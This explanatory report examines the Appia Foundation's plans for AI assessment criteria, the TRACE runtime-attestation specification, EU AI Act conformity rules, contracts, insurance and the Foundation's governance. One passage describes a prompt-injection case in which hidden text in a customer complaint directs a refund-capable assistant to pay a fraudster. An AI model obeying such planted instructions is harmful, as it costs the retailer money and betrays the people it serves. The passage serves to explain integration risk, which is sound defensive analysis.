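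Giving an assistant new tools changes the consequences of its mistakes, even though the model's weights stay the same. An assistant that gives a customer wrong information about refunds is a nuisance, but one that can issue refunds may lose the retailer a lot of money. New data can also cause problems. If the integrator connects the assistant to internal documents, it may quote them to customers. The usual remedy is a change trigger, a rule that certain changes require a new assessment. Adding a tool that can spend money, send messages or read personal data might require one, while adding a page of opening hours could wait for the next scheduled check.

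Sometimes the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. If the integrator's software requests the model by a general name, the supplier can switch that name to a newer version. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and to keep the assessed version available for a fixed period. The integrator can also request an exact version and ask it the same questions every day to check for changes, but small changes are hard to spot because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

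An expiry date limits how long a change to the model can go unnoticed. If certificates last a year, a retailer could rely on outdated evidence for almost that long. Three-month certificates reduce the risk but need four times as many renewals. A fixed date also works badly for a supplier that updates its model every few weeks, so it would have to supplement change triggers rather than replace them.

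Confidentiality is another problem, because a full test report may contain trade secrets or show attackers where the model is weak. The supplier may therefore prefer to share only a short certificate, but then the integrator can't judge whether the tests suit its product. Suppliers often give their full SOC 2 reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Appia could adopt the same approach and require the short certificate to include at least the version, the conditions and the measured values.

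Outside assessors also have trouble getting access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes *Double Blind Evals*, an August 2026 technical report by a group of thirty led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined. An assessor who tests a model through the owner's interface has to show the owner the test questions, which the owner could later use in training. The assessor could keep them secret by running the model elsewhere, but that requires the weights. Trask's group knew of no company that had handed over a frontier model's weights for that purpose. The group aims to protect both sides' secrets, and carried out a live evaluation on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

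Failures between sound components, like the scrambled dates in the CV example, are the hardest to catch, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. Suppose the model maker has shown that its model refuses harmful requests from users, and the integrator has shown that its refund tool pays only when the assistant tells it to. A fraudster then sends a complaint containing hidden text that tells the assistant to refund a stranger's order to the fraudster's card. If the assistant treats that text as a legitimate instruction, the tool pays the fraudster, even if both suppliers' evidence is accurate.

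No one can calculate a system's reliability from the scores of its parts alone. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, and the model behind it complies with 1 in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 harmful requests will get past both. If the same cleverly worded requests defeat both, 1 in 100 will. The certificates for the filter and the model would be the same in either case, so the integrator would have to test the two together to find out which figure is right.

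Electrical safety standards already cover products built from separately tested components. Under IEC 60335-1, a kettle may fail to conform even if its thermostat conforms to its own standard, so the laboratory also tests the complete kettle. Galisai (2026), a white paper on European AI standards, also starts from the premise that AI systems are typically components of larger systems. It proposes general standards for processes and the structure of evidence, with separate profiles that set thresholds for each sector.

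The integrator would test the assembled assistant, and the retailer would test it again with its own policies and data. In the invented case, these tests would fall under the 20 integration criteria and the 15 deployment criteria, respectively, so both companies would still need to run them even if they reused the model's evidence.

### TRACE: a record of what ran

These remedies work only if the retailer knows which model and settings are in use. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a specification for records that could help show this. It is mainly for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence. The Linux Foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that the software company OPAQUE had contributed TRACE, after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. TII (2026) points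 out that a company running a model on its own infrastructure knows where the computation happens, but not whether the approved model and policies have stayed in place.

TRACE depends on a feature of some processors called a trusted execution environment. It keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The processor can also prove to an outsider which program it started, a procedure known as remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how this works:

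1. The outsider sends the machine a fresh challenge, usually a random number.
2. The processor produces a signed report containing that number and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the program's initial code and configuration. The signing key can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old report.

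A TRACE record combines this proof with other information in one signed file. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on the public index of Python software, includes an example for an agent that processes payments. The table lists the example's main contents, along with questions that a customer would have to answer another way.

| Part of the record | Contents in the example | What remains unknown |
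|---|---|---|
| Model | Maker, name, version and fingerprint of the weights | Whether the model is accurate or fair |
| Runtime | The type of AMD protection and the program's fingerprint | Whether someone interfered with the program after it started |
| Policy | Version, fingerprint and a setting that enforces the policy | Whether the policy is a good one |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whether someone classified the data correctly |
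| Tool use | Three calls, and a fingerprint of their transcript | Whether the agent should have made those calls |
| Appraisal | The verifier and its favourable result | Whether the verifier is independent |

The fingerprint of the weights would be especially useful for passing evidence from the model's maker to the retailer. If the model's certificate contained the same fingerprint, the retailer could confirm that it was using the version the assessor had tested. If the model were updated without notice, the fingerprints would no longer match. Neither project has published a plan to include the fingerprint in certificates.

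It would also work only if the protected software calculated the fingerprint from the weights it had loaded. The processor's measurement covers the initial code and configuration. If an operator typed in the expected fingerprint, the signature would protect the entry from later changes, but the entry could still be false.

Many companies could not get such a record for the model they use. If the agent runs in a protected environment but sends its requests to a model elsewhere, the record would show that the agent made a request but not which weights produced the answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in September that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer protected execution through their model interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it. The paper still estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for it within two to three years, because the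 hardware is already in commercial use. Some smaller providers, including NEAR AI Cloud and Tinfoil, already offer it, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

Even a complete record requires trust in several parties. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that the customer has to trust the chip manufacturer's assurances and the verifier's independence. The cloud provider also has to physically protect the machines. *πCreds* (2026) describes a practical attack in which someone with access to the hardware extracts the signing key, making the attestation worthless. Chip manufacturers do not claim to protect against such physical attacks.

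Showing that a program has stayed intact is also harder than showing that it started correctly. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, helped set up a working group on continuous attestation because trust in running programs was "not well understood". A related draft, MITRE's *CRAF Annex A Compliance Control Mapping* (2026), would let a verifier issue a signed, dated statement for an individual security control, with the evidence that satisfies it. Appia could use statements like these for criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a required filter was running. They would help little with criteria that call for judgement, such as whether the retailer handles complaints fairly.

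Protected hardware might also let a supplier prove a model's test results without handing over the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites research on "property cards", which use such hardware to prove results on tests of performance, fairness or safety. The customer would still have to decide whether a test was relevant to its own use.

TRACE is at an early stage. PyPI labels version 0.1 a developer preview and warns that later versions may be incompatible with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software library in ten weeks. These downloads suggest interest but are a poor measure of use, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

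It is unclear who runs the technical work. TII named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as its host. Infosecurity Magazine first reported the same, but corrected its article after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

No formal link between TRACE and Appia was publicly known by early December 2026. Both belong to the Linux Foundation, and Microsoft is involved in both. OPAQUE (2026) announced on 16 July that it had joined Appia, but in the same announcement it listed TRACE among the specifications it hoped to contribute to the Agentic AI Foundation, a separate Linux Foundation project. OPAQUE also spoke of bringing its wider work on verifiable AI to both foundations, so Appia's members may still accept TRACE records as evidence. They would first have to write a criterion that such a record could help satisfy.

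## Would meeting the specifications satisfy a law, a customer or an insurer?

When the Linux Foundation launched Appia on 17 June 2026, it said that regulations around the world were "moving to active enforcement" and that business partners wanted evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and vendor evaluations. The first claim was only partly right for the EU, because the European Parliament had voted a day earlier to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those are the duties that require a conformity assessment. The second claim may matter more to Appia, because a customer can demand conformity with any specification, whereas EU law gives special weight only to standards from a process that Appia is not part of.

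### Which EU rules applied by December 2026

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems in detail, sets some transparency rules for systems such as chatbots, and has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models. These parts start to apply on different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the resulting dates.

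| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses; duties on staff training |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these rules and of the earlier ones |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; deadline for older generative systems to mark their output |
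| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Act therefore already applies to the retailer's customer-service assistant, because its supplier must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The supplier of the CV-screening tool has until 2 December 2027 to comply. The dates show when authorities gained their powers, not how often they have used them.

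Legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. Appia's founders could fairly point out that a shortage of usable criteria helped cause the delay. But the delay also made their project less urgent, since fewer companies need an assessment soon.

A vendor that lawfully sells its CV tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it after that date without an assessment, until it significantly changes the design. Software that changes every month may soon lose this exemption, depending on what counts as significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

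National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, enforce most of the rules for AI systems. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendments, it is also the sole supervisor of many systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool sold by the maker of the language model it is based on, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool that an independent vendor built on the same model.

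The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that some countries, including Italy and Ireland, had set up their national enforcement authorities, while several others had not yet appointed theirs.

### The United States and South Korea

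The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's assessment procedures, but some state laws refer to outside standards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A specification that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had helped to write would be an obvious candidate for the last category.

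The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day and goes a little further. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI, or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. An Appia specification might qualify one day, but a company that relied on one would be taking a chance, because the attorney general could argue that a new industry document did not yet have that recognition or was not a risk framework.

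South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year, so "active enforcement" doesn't describe the situation there well either. The law encourages companies to have high-impact AI verified or certified in advance, and directs public bodies to give priority to products verified or certified this way. The Korean authorities would decide whether a certificate based on Appia counts.

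### How the AI Act has a high-risk system assessed

Most of the work falls on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market. It has to write technical documentation before the sale. Annex IV of the Act lists what this must cover, including the system's purpose and design, the data used to train it, the test results, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan for monitoring the system in use. The documentation must let an authority judge whether the system meets the requirements. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form, which outside assessors will have to accept, but the Commission has yet to draw it up.

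For the CV tool, the next stage is "internal control", set out in Annex VI:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, data, complaints and so on, meets the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation and decides whether the tool meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security.
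3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and the way it monitors the tool after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. This is a first-party assessment, because nobody outside the company has to examine the tool first. For an employer, the CE mark on a recruitment product is therefore the vendor's own statement that it conforms.

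The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Under Annex VII, the notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can ask for access to the trained model only after exhausting other reasonable means. It also carries out periodic audits.

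According to Regulation 2026/1744, biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, are currently the only systems listed in Annex III that can require assessment by a notified body. A provider of one of these can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own substitute for them, in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. If the AI Office supervises the system, the Office is also responsible for that assessment and has a notified body carry it out.

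High-risk AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, for all the AI requirements. Conformity with an Appia specification would not meet this condition, so a manufacturer with excellent evidence could still have to pay for an outside assessment that a competitor using harmonised standards could avoid.

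Internal control is the weakest part of these procedures. A vendor has an incentive to interpret its own test results generously, and employers and applicants have no independent report to compare them with. According to the recitals to the original Act, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers had experience mainly of product safety. That is a reasonable argument about capacity, but it doesn't make a vendor's assessment of its own recruitment tool more reliable. A national authority can investigate later, although by then the tool may have ranked many thousands of people.

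Appia could be useful in this gap. A vendor could voluntarily ask an outside assessor to check the CV tool against published criteria, then give the report to its customers. The vendor's own declaration would still be the one that counts legally.

### Why an Appia specification carries no legal presumption

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers that requirement. The provider then does not have to argue that the standard's tests are the right ones. An authority can still act, for instance if the system proves dangerous. The Commission described the effect more strongly in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, writing that manufacturers who rely on such standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law.

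A document gets this status in four steps:

1. The Commission formally requests a standard.
2. One of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications institute ETSI) writes and publishes it.
3. The Commission checks the text against the Act, a review that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as substantive.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

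The last step is essential because the presumption applies only to standards that appear in the Official Journal, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. An Appia specification, however good, would have been through none of the four steps.

The Commission has endorsed a code of practice that makers of general-purpose models can rely on to show that they meet their duties, but the 2026 amendments state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". An industry specification that the Commission has not reviewed can hardly have more legal weight than such a code.

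The Foundation writes criteria, and at launch it had not assessed anything. But Le Monde Informatique's headline, *La fondation Appia évalue la conformité réglementaire des IA*, said that it assesses AI's regulatory conformity. The confusion is partly linguistic, because the French word "conformité" means both conformity and compliance.

### One harmonised standard so far

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, and the Commission set a new one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation from the Council of the European Union gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the Commission revised its request only in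 June 2025. The committee missed both dates for most of the standards.

To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, the committee leaves comments from the consultation for the next version, so a fault that someone has already pointed out can remain in the published standard until then.

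The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. As of 21 October, it was the only one, according to the European Parliament's researchers, and the rest were still in development.

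An undated factsheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives larger numbers for JTC 21: 18 published documents and 35 in development. These include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the 18 is not a count of harmonised standards.

The new standard, EN 18286, covers how a provider runs its organisation, which is the subject of Article 17. The requirements for the system itself are in Articles 8 to 15 and include data quality, accuracy and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The provider of the CV tool can use it to organise its work, but no harmonised standard sets how accurate the tool must be or how to measure its bias.

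No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models either. The Commission had not even requested one by October 2026.

These gaps leave room for an Appia specification. Annex IV requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe how it met the Act's requirements and to list the other standards and technical specifications it used. The CV tool's provider could name an Appia specification there, with its version, and attach the assessor's report. It would also have to explain why passing those criteria shows that the tool meets the Act. If the Appia criterion required a selection ratio of 0.8 between groups, for example, an authority could reply that EU discrimination law has no such threshold and ask for other evidence. The provider would be in a stronger position if it had applied a harmonised standard that covered the point.

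This opportunity may be temporary. When JTC 21 publishes its standards on data and accuracy, they may define terms or tests differently from Appia. Appia would then have to revise its documents or leave companies to run two sets of tests.

### From industry specification to international standard

The Joint Development Foundation (JDF), Appia's host, can submit a finished specification to JTC 1, the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. The Publicly Available Specification (PAS) procedure lets a recognised outside organisation submit a complete document instead of having a committee write a new one. National standards bodies then vote on the document. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

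Two other Linux Foundation specifications have been through this. OpenChain describes how a company should manage the licences of the open source software it uses. SPDX is a format for listing the components of a piece of software.

| Specification | First version | ISO/IEC standard | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChain | October 2016 | ISO/IEC 5230, December 2020 | About 4 years |
| SPDX | August 2011 | ISO/IEC 5962, August 2021 | 10 years |

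The PAS procedure itself took much less time than these totals suggest. The Linux Foundation announced in May 2020 that JDF had become a recognised submitter and had put OpenChain forward, and the standard was published about seven months later. Companies had spent the earlier years using and revising the specifications, so the national bodies were voting on something with a record of use. Appia's first documents will have no such record unless the Foundation waits for companies to use them before submitting them.

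Appia's specifications may also be harder to agree on than SPDX. Two companies can exchange an SPDX file without agreeing on what makes software good. But a criterion for bias in recruitment needs a threshold, and countries with different discrimination laws may want different thresholds. JTC 1's subcommittee on AI, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001, might also object to a document that overlapped with its work.

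An ISO/IEC number would make an Appia specification easier to cite in contracts and regulations, but it would not create a presumption of conformity in the EU. For that, JTC 21 would have to adopt the document as a European standard under a Commission request that covered its subject, and the Commission would have to review and cite it. JTC 21 does not automatically adopt existing standards. ISO/IEC 42001 was already available when CEN and CENELEC produced EN 18286 specifically for the AI Act.

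If Appia finished a specification in January 2027 and JTC 1 approved it in seven months, as it did with OpenChain, approval would come in August 2027. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its public consultation to the Official Journal, under the accelerated procedure. At the same pace, the Appia text would gain its presumption of conformity in August 2028, about eight months after the rules on recruitment tools begin to apply. This is a rough estimate that assumes no pauses between stages, so the real date would probably be later.

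Because harmonised standards have such strong effects, people outside the committees care how they are developed. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the European Commission to ensure more openness in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If an Appia specification entered the European process, the same demand would presumably apply to how an industry group had first developed it.

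### Recognition by regulators and courts

A government can also refer to a specification directly, as a US agency did with SPDX. In July 2021, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the minimum contents of a software component list and named SPDX as one of three suitable formats. It did so a month before the ISO/IEC standard came out, which suggests that wide use can matter as much as formal status.

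In Europe, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 if harmonised standards are late or inadequate. These carry the same presumption. The Commission could borrow from an Appia text, but a company that had followed the original would have to check the Commission's version for differences. The Commission could more easily mention Appia in guidance. Companies and authorities would take notice, but an authority could still disagree with the result in a particular case.

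Another possible route is the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, which lets the Commission identify information technology specifications from outside the official standards bodies so that public buyers can refer to them in tenders. The organisations that write them must meet conditions on openness, consensus and transparency. The scheme is mainly meant to help different products work together, so a set of assessment criteria would be an unusual candidate.

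A widely used specification can acquire some legal weight without any official decision. The AI Act repeatedly refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If most recruitment vendors tested their tools in the way Appia described, an authority might ask a vendor that did less to explain why. Courts also consider industry practice when they decide whether a company was careless, but it is rarely conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losses in a storm because the boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them. A company that met every Appia criterion could still lose a case if the whole industry had overlooked an obvious precaution.

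### What a customer could do with it

Contracts are the quickest way to put a specification into effect, because two companies can agree to use it on the day it is published. Buyers of AI software commonly send vendors a long questionnaire about security, data and testing. Each vendor answers similar questions, worded slightly differently, for many customers. Almost any vendor would say yes to a question such as "Do you test your product for bias?", and buyers often have no way to check the answers.

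With a finished Appia specification, the buyer could instead ask for the assessor's report, including the measured results and a list of any modules the vendor left out. The buyer could also ask for notice before any change that would require a new assessment.

The buyer could write these into the contract, together with a right to cancel if the product stopped conforming. The specification would then bind the vendor like any other contract term. Normally only the buyer and the vendor could enforce it, so an applicant whom the CV tool had rejected unfairly would usually have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

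The AI Act will soon make some of these agreements compulsory. Under Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component within it must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article does not set out which test results or documents are enough. An Appia module for model makers could fill in that part of the agreement, so that each pair of companies would not have to negotiate it from scratch.

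The same article now specifies what an original provider must give a company that turns its system into a high-risk one: technical documentation, warnings of known limitations and access for testing. The provider has no such duty if it has clearly ruled out that change, and cautious providers may do so in their standard terms. A fine-tuner who ignored the exclusion would become responsible for a high-risk system and have no right under this rule to the evidence it needed. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the duty to sign an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Appia's system for passing on evidence would help in these cases only if the supplier chose to take part.

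Large companies can spread a specification faster than governments can. In 2004, for example, Mastercard, one of Appia's founding members, and other card companies issued PCI DSS, a common security standard for businesses that handle card data. They enforce it mainly through contracts with banks, which pass the obligation on to shops. A shop that ignores the standard risks financial charges or losing the ability to accept cards, even where no law mentions it. When Appia launched, neither Mastercard nor any other member had announced a similar requirement for AI suppliers.

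If customers did require an assessment, the cost would be hardest on small vendors. A vendor with ten customers may have to pay nearly as much for a report as a large company that can spread the cost over thousands, and could lose business to a larger rival whose product is no better.

Public buyers have less freedom. Under the EU's procurement rules, an authority can ask for a test report or certificate from a conformity assessment body, but it must accept equivalent evidence. A city buying a chatbot could name an Appia specification in its tender, but it would have to consider a bidder who proved the same things in another way. Its officials would need enough expertise to judge whether that bidder's evidence was equivalent.

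### What an insurer needs to know

Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety-testing organisation whose UL mark appears on many electrical products, began in 1894 with money from fire insurers worried about electric wiring. Armilla AI, a founding member of Appia, hopes for a similar connection between assessment and insurance.

Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that AI systems become more insurable as people assess them against credible, shared criteria. He said common proof "lets underwriters price AI risk and stand behind it". In Armilla's July 2026 post, Dawson wrote that underwriters need evidence of how likely a system is to fail and how severe the consequences would be.

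Armilla has a commercial interest in this argument because it assesses AI systems and arranges insurance for them, and a common specification could make its assessments cheaper and bring it more customers. The argument is still sound. An insurer estimates its average cost by multiplying the expected number of losses by their average size, then adds an amount for expenses, profit and the risk of an unusually bad year.

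A pass or fail result provides little of this. The models in the earlier example, which refuse 95.2% and 99.9% of improper requests, would both pass a 95% threshold. If each ran a retailer's assistant that could issue refunds and received 1,000 fraudulent requests in a year, the first would pay out on 48 and the second on one. The cost also depends on how large a refund the retailer lets the assistant approve.

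| Expected yearly loss | Average refund €200 | Average refund €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 95.2% | €9,600 | €240,000 |
| Refuses 99.9% | €200 | €5,000 |

The highest figure is 1,200 times the lowest, yet all four arrangements would have the same certificate. The insurer could tell the rows apart by the measured refusal rate. It would have to ask the retailer about the refund limit to tell the columns apart, because the model's maker doesn't control that limit. A laboratory test also doesn't show how many fraudsters will try.

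Passing could still be useful as a minimum condition. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover a company that lets staff log in with only a password. An insurer could similarly decline any assistant that had failed an Appia assessment and price the others on further evidence. The insurer would also have to decide what happens when a certificate lapses. If the model's maker released a new version in March and the retailer had it assessed in June, the retailer might have no cover in between.

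Over time, insurers could learn from claims whether conforming systems cause fewer losses, but they would need many policies. Suppose that 4% of customers without a certificate make a claim each year, compared with 2% of those with one. An insurer would need about 1,140 customers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year, at the usual 5% significance level. By then many of the systems would have changed, and the insurer would have to judge whether the old claims were still relevant to the new versions.

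The hardest problem for an insurer is that many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 200 retailers, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million loss in a given year. It would pay an average of €2 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than six claims in a year is below 0.5%. If all 200 retailers use one model and a single flaw causes every loss, the average is still €2 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying €200 million at once. Insurers have already begun to protect themselves. Since January 2026, optional wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

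Appia's specifications cannot make losses independent, and reusing evidence may make them more correlated. The planned typology might help more than the certificates. If every certificate named the exact model and version in a product, an insurer could count how many of its customers relied on that model and stop adding more before the total became too large.

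## Who governs the Foundation and writes its specifications?

According to the Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain*, its members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. These companies will decide, for example, whether an Appia report gives an insurer a model's measured refusal rate or only records that the model passed. Most of them make, sell or use the kinds of system that the specifications will cover, so it matters who can vote, who sees the drafts and who approves the final text.

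No public copy of Appia's charter, membership agreement or fees was known by early December 2026. The best guide to its rules is the standard set of contracts that the Joint Development Foundation (JDF) gives its projects. JDF's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) contains version 6.0 of these contracts, as used by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes specifications for recording where images and other media come from. Appia's rules are probably similar, because its members work under JDF's framework and its membership tiers have the same names as C2PA's. But the contracts let each project choose among options, and Appia's choices are unknown.

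### How a JDF project works

Each Joint Development Foundation (JDF) project is a "series", a separate unit inside a Delaware company, with its own members and scope. JDF sets up the unit and supplies the contracts but does not run the project. According to its FAQ, it monitors projects to make sure they respect its nonprofit status and regulatory guidelines. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, was describing the venue when he called Appia a "neutrally governed environment" at the launch. Nobody at JDF is responsible for checking whether, for example, a criterion for bias is strict enough.

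All members sign the same documents, and JDF does not let individual companies negotiate changes. The project charter sets out how the steering committee works. Each working group has its own charter, which defines the group's subject and its rules on patents and copyright.

The steering committee holds most of the power. It admits new members, approves changes to the working groups' charters and gives final approval to every specification. It also decides whether to submit a specification to another body, such as ISO/IEC. With enough votes, it can expel a member or close the project.

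The table shows what each tier can do under version 6.0.

| | Steering member | General member | Contributor member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join working groups | Any | Any | Only those the steering committee designates |
| Vote in a working group when consensus fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choose someone for the steering committee | Yes, under one of two options | No | No |
| Pay fees, if the project charges them | Yes, and must join the Linux Foundation | Yes, and must join the Linux Foundation | No fee mentioned |

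Under the other option, the steering committee picks its own members. The Trust over IP Foundation, a Joint Development Foundation (JDF) project on digital trust, chose this option in an earlier version of the contracts, which JDF supplied in 2023. Trust over IP also chose to charge fees.

In its FAQ, Appia invites newcomers to join "across general and contributing tiers" and does not mention steering seats. General members are to shape the direction of all the work, while contributing members take part in particular workstreams. If Appia follows the standard contracts, a company that joins now could help write a specification but not vote on its final approval. It was unclear in early December which of the 13 founders held steering seats and what they had paid for them.

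### How many votes it takes

Under JDF's rules, the steering committee and the working groups try to decide by consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition". The chairperson judges whether they have reached it. If they haven't, a decision needs the votes of at least 75% of all active voting members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A company counts as active if it has taken part in the past three months, and it gets one vote however many employees or subsidiaries attend.

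If all 13 founders could vote in one working group, a decision would need ten votes, so any four companies could block it. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could do so together, but Armilla AI, Naaia and Nemko would need a fourth company.

Smaller groups may be less balanced, and JDF requires only two participants. If Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nemko made up a working group on language models, the three model makers would have the 75% of the votes needed to adopt a test over Nemko's objection. If Siemens joined, a test would need four of the five votes, so the model makers would need support from Siemens or Nemko. Appia's varied membership will therefore protect the criteria only if companies with different interests join the same working groups.

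### From draft to finished specification

JDF offers two ways of developing a specification. In its "traditional" mode, a text goes through these steps:

1. The working group approves a document as its draft, which becomes the basis for further work.
2. When the group thinks the draft is complete, it approves the text again.
3. For 30 days, participants can declare that they will not license particular patents.
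4. The steering committee approves the final version.
5. The project's chairperson publishes it in the way the working group has agreed.

JDF lets projects publish final texts to members only, but Appia has promised to make its specifications public.

The procedure does not include a public consultation. A working group can choose to take comments from outsiders, who must first sign an agreement. Members' discussions are formally "not confidential", but members may not disclose unpublished material without permission. A member that thought a draft criterion was too weak would therefore need permission to post it online and ask independent researchers for their opinion.

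A member that loses a vote can appeal only against procedural errors and has 30 days to do so. The 2023 contracts allowed appeals against steering committee decisions in general. Under the newer rules, a member could not appeal on the grounds that a threshold was too low if the group had held the vote properly.

The other option, "Community Specification" mode, uses an online repository like those open source programmers use. If the repository is public, outsiders can follow each change and see who proposed it. This would fit Zemlin's promise that Appia would build its framework "in the open". Appia had not said publicly which mode it would use, and no public draft was known by early December.

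### Patents and copyright

Suppose an Appia criterion requires a particular method for detecting whether a model has memorised personal data, and a member has patented that method. Without further rules, the member could charge every assessor who used it, or refuse to let a competitor use it.

JDF's royalty-free options prevent this by committing working group participants to license the patents needed to apply the specification. A participant can exclude particular patent claims, but only by giving notice during set periods, so the group has a chance to choose another method before the steering committee approves the text. A company that leaves is still bound for material already in a draft, and so is anyone who buys the patent.

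This protection has gaps. A working group can choose to have no patent licence, and even if it has one, companies outside the group have made no promise. Patents are more likely to affect technical tests than requirements such as keeping a record of complaints.

Copyright determines what people can do with the finished text. Under one JDF option, the usual licence lets anyone copy a specification but not distribute an adapted version, including a translation. A Polish trade association would therefore need permission to publish the recruitment criteria in Polish with thresholds adjusted to local law. Under another option, members license their contributions on terms that allow adaptation as long as the adapter gives credit. Either option is compatible with Appia's promise of free and public specifications.

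### What the founders stand to gain

The founders have different reasons to want common criteria. The last two columns of the table are inferences from their businesses, not positions they have announced.

| Group | Founding members | Possible benefit | Criteria they might favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and computing suppliers | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | One set of evidence for many customers | Tests close to those they already run |
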